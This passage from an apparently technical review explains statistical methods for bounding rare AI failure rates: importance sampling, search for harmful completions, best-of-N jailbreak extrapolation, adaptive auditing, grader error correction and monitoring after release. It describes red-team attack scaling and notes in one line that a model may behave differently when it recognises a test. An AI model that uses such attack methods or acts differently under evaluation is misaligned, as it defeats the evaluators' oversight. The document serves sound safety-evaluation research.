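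Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that most methods for rare events produce only an estimate or an approximate interval. A guarantee needs a bound that holds for finite samples, and a test with flexible stopping needs one that holds at every sample size. Such bounds exist if the weights have a known maximum.

That maximum also has to be small. If every harmful answer were at least 100 times as likely from the steered model as from the original, the original's failure rate would be at most a hundredth of the steered model's. The evaluator could then bound the steered model's failure rate by ordinary sampling and divide that bound by 100. But nobody can check the ratio for every possible harmful answer. Mixing the two models in equal shares guarantees only that each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the weight could still reach about a million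 after 20 tokens.

Importance sampling is therefore more useful for finding dangerous prompts and comparing versions of a model than for deciding that a model passes. It also requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through an online service. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning and conversations but didn't test those extensions.

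Related methods differ in what they treat as random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considered small models that always choose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. Importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both beat plain sampling. A full failure rate combines randomness in the input with randomness in how the model samples its output.

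In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a second one. They periodically move the budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure. They judge this from the model's activations, so their method also needs access to the model's internals.

### Adding up harmful answers

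Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the failure rate that involves no sampling error. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each step adds one token, and find the probability of a partial answer by multiplying the token probabilities along its path. If an answer counts as harmful as soon as it contains harmful text, whatever follows, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far. The true failure rate is at least this total.

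The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm extends the branches that are both probable and close to a "harmful" direction in the model's activations. If that direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound still holds.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. With 1,000 generated tokens, the search found lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer as high as 0.00006%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave intervals that started at 0 and ended between 3.8% and 5.2%. The comparison favours the search, because 1,000 tokens give ordinary sampling only about 70 to 95 complete answers. For another model, Phi-4, the best lower bound was about three in a hundred trillion.

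The search can also find ways of failing that sampling would miss. In one case, the opening token "IAA" was improbable but still among the ten most likely choices, and the model gave a harmful answer whenever it chose that token.

A lower bound can prove that a system fails too often, but it can't prove that the system passes. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some in a part of the tree it didn't reach. An equally certain upper bound would require adding up the probabilities of harmless answers until the total was almost 1, and there are too many possible long answers to do that. The upper bounds that Nazeri and colleagues report come from the Clopper-Pearson method, so certifying a very low failure rate still takes a very large number of samples. Their algorithm needs token probabilities and activations, and so far it covers one prompt at a time.

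### Proving part of the system safe

For ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar use an automated solver to prove that the program behaves correctly on some regions of its inputs, and sample only from the rest. If the unproven region receives a share w of the inputs and the program fails there with probability r, the overall failure rate is w · r. To show that this is below p0, the evaluator only has to show that r is below p0/w, which takes about 3w/p0 trials without a failure.

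For a limit of one failure in a billion, plain sampling takes three billion runs:

| Share of inputs left unproven | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 billion |
| 0.1% | 3 million |
| 0.0001% | 3,000 |
| one in a billion or less | none |

These numbers were calculated, not measured in an experiment. At each step, the tool, DiSE, either attempts another proof or draws more samples, whichever should narrow the interval more for the same share of the budget. In one example, the solver proves that a program is safe on all inputs below 50, which make up 99.4% of the inputs it receives. DiSE then samples only from the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative as a run on a random input.

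The savings depend on the program. In a test of whether a condition with a true rate of 0.67% was above or below a threshold, DiSE needed about 520 runs no matter how close the threshold was. Plain sampling could not decide within 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. But on 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on 64 and a wider one on 62. It gave an exact answer for 59 of the 126, which sampling alone can never do.

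The method assumes that the program is deterministic, or that its random seed is treated as an input, and that the input distribution is known exactly. The solver works on whole-number arithmetic and yes-or-no conditions. Nazeri and colleagues note that existing proof methods cannot readily be applied to large language models because their inputs and outputs are too complex.

An evaluator may be able to reduce the number of trials needed by proving something about the ordinary code around the model. Suppose an agent can send email only during tasks with a special permission, and engineers prove that the code blocks every other attempt. If 1% of tasks carry that permission, then to show that fewer than 0.01% of all tasks leak data by email, the evaluator only has to show that fewer than 1% of permitted tasks do. That takes 299 permitted trials without a leak, instead of 29,956 trials drawn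 from all tasks. The result depends on the 1% being correct. If 3% of real tasks carry the permission, the same 299 trials show only that the overall rate is below 0.03%.

### Extrapolating from a small number of attempts

An attacker may make many more attempts than an evaluator's budget allows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

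They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, with parameters a and b estimated from the data. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then

1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. For large N, the share that still resists shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). A small a means that many requests have success rates near zero, so further attempts add little.

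The version that worked best starts from the observed share S after n attempts and predicts

1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^a.

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. On average, such predictions were within 1.66 percentage points of the measured share, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (That is the abstract's figure. The introduction gives 1.25.)

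The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more effective. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the data. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* reports data that a single beta distribution could not represent, with one peak for requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and another for requests that rarely or never succeeded.

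This matters most when failures are rare. A request with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, so 100 attempts barely distinguish it from a request that can never succeed. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A prediction for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. Extrapolation is useful for planning a larger test or warning that a model may be weaker than it looks, but a certificate based on it would depend on a part of the curve for which the evaluator has almost no data.

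### Searching for a weak group

An average failure rate can hide a group of cases on which the system often fails, just as it can hide a hazard the system handles poorly, but the evaluator may not know which cases belong to the group. If a system fails 20% of the time on 2% of cases and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.4%. In 1,000 random trials, about 20 will come from the weak group, and the roughly four failures among them will look random.

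When failures are rare or concentrated, auditors often choose each test case based on earlier results. This makes weaknesses easier to find, but the cases no longer represent ordinary use, so the usual statistical tests don't apply. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) set out two hypotheses for such an audit to test. They define a *failure mode* as any group that makes up at least a set share of cases (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold.

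- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode by trial m and choose only groups below the threshold from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error rate.

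The auditor tests the first hypothesis by betting, using an e-process like those described earlier. In each round, they choose a suspicious group, draw a random case from it, and bet that the system will do badly. If no failure mode exists, none of these bets is favourable, so the auditor can change groups at any time, for any reason. They declare a failure mode when their capital reaches 20.

Suppose the required success rate is 85% and the auditor bets that the true rate is 60%. Each failed case multiplies the capital by 0.40/0.15, or 2.7, and each success multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.7. If the group's true success rate is 60%, the auditor needs about 16 cases, according to the growth formula from the section on e-processes. An auditor who doesn't know which group is failing will need more, because bets on groups that meet the required rate lose capital.

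### Why a pass has to wait

The auditor can declare a failure mode at any time but cannot usefully declare a pass before trial m. Two audits can be identical up to trial m − 1 and then diverge. In the first, the auditor never settles on a weak group. In the second, the earlier results lead the auditor to one at trial m. No test can tell the two apart before then, so any rule that often passes the first audit early will wrongly pass the second just as often. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test limited to a 5% error rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass before trial m.

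Once the search budget has run out, a second e-process measures the evidence that the chosen groups meet the threshold. With an 85% threshold, a pass takes at least 19 successes in a row, since 0.85^19 is just under 5%. With a 99% threshold, it takes at least 299. Adaptive searching can make failures much quicker to find, but a pass still takes many samples when the allowed failure rate is low.

A pass shows only that the auditor did not keep choosing groups below the threshold after trial m. This is evidence that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the search budget grows. If the auditor is weak, the system may pass just because the search was poor.

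### What the audits found

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated the answers so that they knew where the weakness was. The simulated system was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but less accurate in chemistry, where it scored 25% to 40% in the most severe of three cases and 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth case had no failure mode. They ran each audit 100 times with up to 250 questions and, in the main experiments, a search budget of 40.

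The adaptive auditor had no information about the subjects. After each answer, it retrained a small group of neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, then usually chose its next question from the 5% predicted most likely to be answered wrong. It found the weakness more often than auditors that sampled evenly across the known subjects or used 30 earlier questions to decide where to sample. Those auditors often passed systems that had a real failure mode. Their verdicts were correct for their own searches but could easily mislead a reader.

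An auditor who knew the weak group from the start could reach a verdict in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When there was no failure mode, every method passed the system at a high rate. The better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding the questions on which the system was weakest.

The most successful betting method estimated the failure rate from earlier results and divided its starting capital among bets that began at different times. This allowed for the early period when the auditor was still learning where to look.

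Chemistry makes up 42% of GPQA, so this experiment tests the method on a large weak group, not one near the 5% minimum. The second, more realistic experiment used a language model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories.

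With the threshold at 83%, the system would look acceptable on average. The adaptive auditor learned from the query text to concentrate on the least accurate categories, and the same betting method again detected the failure mode most often. Only an auditor with prior information about the weak categories did better.

These thresholds allow failure rates of 15% and 17%, far above a 1% limit. A stricter limit makes a concentrated failure even quicker to demonstrate, though the hard part is finding the group where it occurs. If the limit within a group is 1% and the system really fails there 20% of the time, a bettor who bets on 20% multiplies the capital by 20 at each failure. Two failures, which take about ten trials, are usually enough to show that the system exceeds the limit.

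Auditors who write their own test cases also have to be careful about what they claim. A group that is common among those cases may be very rare among real users, and finding no weakness is evidence only about the kinds of cases the auditors thought to write.

### When a failed search counts

Kaur gives a way to measure what an unsuccessful search is worth. Let s be the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and t the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. After n independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

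[(1 − s)/(1 − t)]^n.

| Chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model | Chance in an acceptable model | Unsuccessful searches | Odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | divided by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | divided by 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | divided by 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | unchanged |

All four searches find a failure in 90% of unsafe models, but they differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. If a search breaks nearly every model, not breaking one is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. This is why Kaur objects to judging a search by its attack success rate alone. A good search can be far more efficient than a fixed list of prompts. Getting evidence as strong as the first row's from random prompts would take about 4,400 trials without a failure, if the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%.

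To measure s, the evaluator must run the same search on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their searches succeed on them. The GPQA experiment measured a similar rate by planting a weakness and counting how often each auditor found it. The evaluator must also measure t, or at least bound it from above, by running the search on acceptable models.

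The reference model has to resemble the system under test. A deliberately planted weakness may be easier to find than an accidental one. If so, s will be too high and an unsuccessful search will seem more reassuring than it should.

These rates are also estimated from a limited number of searches. If a search finds the weakness in nine out of ten attempts on the reference model, s could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. If s is that low and t is 10%, an unsuccessful search would divide the odds by only 2.3 instead of 9. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, it would divide them by at least 5.5, but few evaluators could run that many expert searches on a model they already know to be unsafe.

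## What can make a valid pass misleading?

The calculations so far assume that the grader marks every trial correctly, that the test cases resemble those from real users, and that the certified system is still the one in use. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a pass can be statistically sound and still be poor evidence of how often the deployed system fails.

### When the grader is wrong

Human grading is slow, so large tests often use another language model as the grader. Let m be the chance that the grader misses a failure, and f the chance that it flags a success as a failure (a false alarm). The test then measures

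observed failure rate = (1 − m) · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose the grader misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms. The observed failure rate is then 0.8 times the true rate, so a bound of 1% on the observed rate implies a bound of 1.25% on the true rate. A system with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail 0.8% of the time and passes the 773-trial test 13% of the time instead of 5%.

A grader's false alarms can make a good system fail the test. If the grader flags 0.5% of successes as failures, a system that fails 0.2% of the time appears to fail about 0.7% of the time. Its chance of passing the 773-trial test is then only 21%, compared with 93% without false alarms.

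When failures are rare, false alarms are easier to fix than misses. A grader with both faults would flag six or seven of a good system's 1,000 trials, and about three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. A person can check the flagged trials in an afternoon, but finding the missed failures would mean searching the other 993 or so.

A grader's overall accuracy is almost no guide to how many failures it misses. If a system fails 0.2% of the time, a grader that passes everything is right 99.8% of the time but catches no failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

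### What a human-labelled sample can correct

If the evaluator knows both error rates, they can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and estimates the error rates from a sample that both people and the model have graded. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to certification. It changes the limit to f + (1 − m − f) · p0 and leaves the observed rate uncorrected.

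If the grader misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of successes, a system at the 1% limit appears to fail 1.3% of the time, and a good system appears to fail 0.66% of the time. These rates are closer together than the true ones, and estimates of them are noisier. By the planning formula for fixed-size tests, telling them apart takes about 2,100 trials instead of 760, even if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly.

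Estimating those rates adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' variance for the corrected rate, rewritten in terms of failures, is

[r(1 − r)/n + p² · m(1 − m)/a + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/b] / (1 − m − f)²,

where r is the observed rate in n automatically graded trials, and people have labelled a failures and b successes. More automated grading shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 labelled successes and the error rates above, the last term alone gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, which is more than a good system's entire failure rate.

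Small samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, one of the two classes had only three labels for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes failures from successes, because its denominator is close to zero.

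Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when an automated grader is worth using. It implies that, for a good system in the running example, human labels alone would give a more powerful test than the grader described above. A grader with no misses would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.2% to be worth adding. These figures are rough because the condition relies on normal approximations, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures. Their main simulation used a 25% failure limit, where an imperfect grader is much more useful.

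For rare failures, it seems simpler to have people check every flag, which removes the false alarms, and then to bound the miss rate. That requires showing the grader some failures that people have already confirmed:

| Confirmed failures shown to the grader | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate (95%) | What an observed bound of 1% then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 40% | about 1.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 28% | about 1.4% |
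| Unlimited | 20% | 20% | 1.25% |

If the miss rate were known to be 20%, the evaluator could allow three failures but would need about 970 trials instead of 773. At 40%, they would need about 1,290, which exceeds the budget. The true requirement is higher because the permitted 5% chance of error has to cover both the bound on the miss rate and the test itself.

The confirmed failures will also probably come from worse systems, because a good system produces only 20 in about 10,000 trials. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one labelled sample across models assumes the grader makes the same errors on each.

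The assumption that a grader's errors in the labelled sample match its errors in the test can fail badly. In the recommendation audit, the grader's error rate was 2% on films, 8% on Yelp and 22% on Amazon. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an interval of −15 to +20 percentage points for a corrected difference between two test conditions. More labels would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't show that the assumption holds.

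### Letting the grader decide alone

An evaluator can decide which of the grader's individual verdicts to trust instead of correcting its total. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a grader scores each agent run. It rejects low-scoring runs as failures, accepts high-scoring runs as successes, and leaves the rest to people. A certificate then bounds the error rate among the runs the grader decides alone.

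The usual certificate ignores the correlation between runs of the same task. Gan and colleagues checked it on 512 runs of 32 simple web tasks, where that correlation was 0.80. The design effect reduces those runs to an effective sample size of about 39. With a 20% error budget, the certificate allowed the grader to decide 98% of the runs. Gan and colleagues then resampled the 32 tasks with replacement 3,000 times. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, although the certificate was supposed to limit this to 5%.

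The 17.5% figure is the worst case reported. With a 10% error budget, the figure was 6.9%, and on the other sets of tasks it was never above 3.2%. The standard certificate's guarantee also held in every simulation with a known true error rate, including three designed to break it. The 17.5% shows how much the error would vary if someone repeated the exercise with similar tasks, which is not quite the same as the chance of a false certificate.

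Their remedy, TaskBoot, builds the resampling into the certificate. For each of 40 score thresholds fixed in advance, it redraws whole tasks many times and recalculates the error rate each time. It accepts a threshold only if nearly all of the resampled rates are within the error budget. On the web tasks, with a 10% error budget, this reduced the share of runs that one grader could decide alone from 86% to 79%. On most of the other sets, it did not reduce that share.

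The larger drawback is that the guarantee becomes approximate. The approximation improves with the number of tasks, and Gan and colleagues tested it in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. Methods with exact guarantees, such as using one run per task, certified nothing on any of their seven sets.

TaskBoot would be dangerous with a 1% limit, because resampling can't produce errors that weren't in the original data. If 20 tasks produce no errors, every resample also has none, and the estimated upper bound is zero. The usual error bars have the same fault and shrink to zero width when no errors are observed. For rare failures, treating each case as one trial, as described earlier, is safer.

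Most of the certified savings also came from rejecting runs, where a mistake discards a success. Safety evaluators worry more about accepting failures, and with a 10% error budget, no grader was certified to accept runs on any of the seven sets.

### Test cases and real use

Even a perfect grader can only grade the cases in the test. Suppose a system fails on every request in Portuguese and never on any other, and one in 100,000 test cases is in Portuguese. The system will complete 1,000 trials without a failure 99% of the time. If the developer then releases it in Brazil, where 95% of requests are in Portuguese, it will fail on 95% of requests.

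Kaur generalizes this construction. Failures can always lie in a region that is arbitrarily rare in the test but arbitrarily common in deployment. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on the deployment failure rate unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test and deployment distributions are related. The transport assumption for multi-step tasks was one example.

The tested failure rate limits the deployed one if there is a cap on how much more common any kind of case is in use than in the test. If the cap is five, the deployed failure rate is at most five times the tested one. Certifying 1% in use then requires certifying 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 trials without a failure instead of 299. No cap exists if the test leaves out some kind of case entirely. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test never includes, they could all fail, which would bring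 the deployed failure rate to at least 1% however well the system did in the test.

Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary use, represented by 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity scale based on shared words, prompts from the same benchmark scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. A neural measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them offers little reassurance.

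These distances are hard to interpret. Prompts on any one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation, and a benchmark of harmful requests is supposed to differ from everyday ones. The real queries represent ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble actual attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of actual attacks and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. A text distance also can't be converted into the kind of cap described above, because two requests can look alike and have very different failure rates.

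A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than it does with real users.

### When the system changes

A certificate lapses when someone changes the weights, the prompts, the tools or the way the model is served. Such changes are common and often hard to see from outside.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The model's API was unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

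Providers may also change what they serve under the same name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services hourly for just over four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. They sent each service the letter "x", requested one token, and compared the probabilities it returned for the most likely tokens with earlier ones. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training, and a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach on one large gateway return these probabilities. For the rest, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare samples of the answers to a fixed set of prompts.

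Either method can tell the evaluator that a certificate has lapsed, though not whether the new system is worse.

Retesting only the behaviour that an update was meant to change saves work but can miss changes elsewhere. Some regulators already lean towards this approach. The EU's AI Act exempts certain changes from reassessment if the developer specified them in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates stay within their declared scope. For updates aimed at one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within that scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions on other subjects, although accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points.

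Usama and Qadir reduced the spillover by also training the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts. They could then certify that at most 5% of decisions outside the scope had changed. This is useful for multiple-choice questions, but changing 5% of decisions could still raise a failure rate above 1%.

The old certificate can still help bound the new model's failure rate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that one model can fail where another succeeds only if their answers differ. The new failure rate is therefore at most the old one plus the rate of disagreement, which the evaluator can measure without grading any answers.

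Suppose the old system had no failures in 1,000 trials. If the evaluator splits the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the two bounds, the old system's failure rate is below 0.37%, and 584 comparisons without a disagreement put the disagreement rate below 0.63%. The new system's failure rate is then below 1%. A fresh zero-failure test would take only 299 trials, so the method reduces grading but not the number of runs. When the models disagree, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly sampled traffic.

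This works for classification and other tasks where identical answers are equally good. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that needs a judge, and the method would rarely help there anyway. Usama and Qadir found that regrouping the requests sent to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its chat responses, a disagreement rate too high for any useful bound.

### Testing after release

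An evaluator can keep grading a sample of real uses after release, so that the cases come from the real distribution instead of the test distribution. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue for this kind of continuous auditing but note that the correct outcome may arrive late or never. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed sequential tests that raise an alarm only when performance has become significantly worse, and not for harmless changes in the traffic.

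The bettor from the section on e-processes can do this by betting on failures instead of successes. The null hypothesis is now that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the bet is tuned to a rate of 2%, each failure doubles the capital and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. The evaluator raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20, so a system that stays within the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it. The alarm comes after about 120 graded uses on average if the failure rate is 5% from the first day, and after about 770 if it is 2%.

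A long period with few failures makes this bettor slow to raise an alarm. After 1,000 uses of a system that fails 0.2% of the time, the capital has typically fallen below a thousandth of a unit. If the failure rate then jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about 470 further uses, compared with 120 for a bettor who still has the full unit. Dividing the starting unit among bettors who begin on different dates shortens the delay. One who starts with an eighth of a unit just before the jump has to multiply it by 160 instead of 20, which takes about 200 uses. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses such a mixture to decide when to undo a release. Its method audits a random share of releases against live outcomes, and auditing a smaller share mainly delays the trigger.

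Automated grading can speed up the alarm a little. In a simulation from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. A monitor that combined a few human labels with a model's judgments raised the alarm at about step 500, while the standard method raised it at about step 530.

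The absence of an alarm does not renew a certificate, because the monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence of danger. To renew the certificate, the evaluator has to run the original test again.

Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after an alarm. Capital won by betting on the old system is not evidence about the new one, so the bettor starts again with one unit of capital.

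Frequent updates also make a false pass more likely, as do repeated rounds of repair and retesting. Balachandran, like Usama and Qadir, avoids this by spreading a single error allowance over the whole sequence of updates, which makes each test stricter than it would be on its own.
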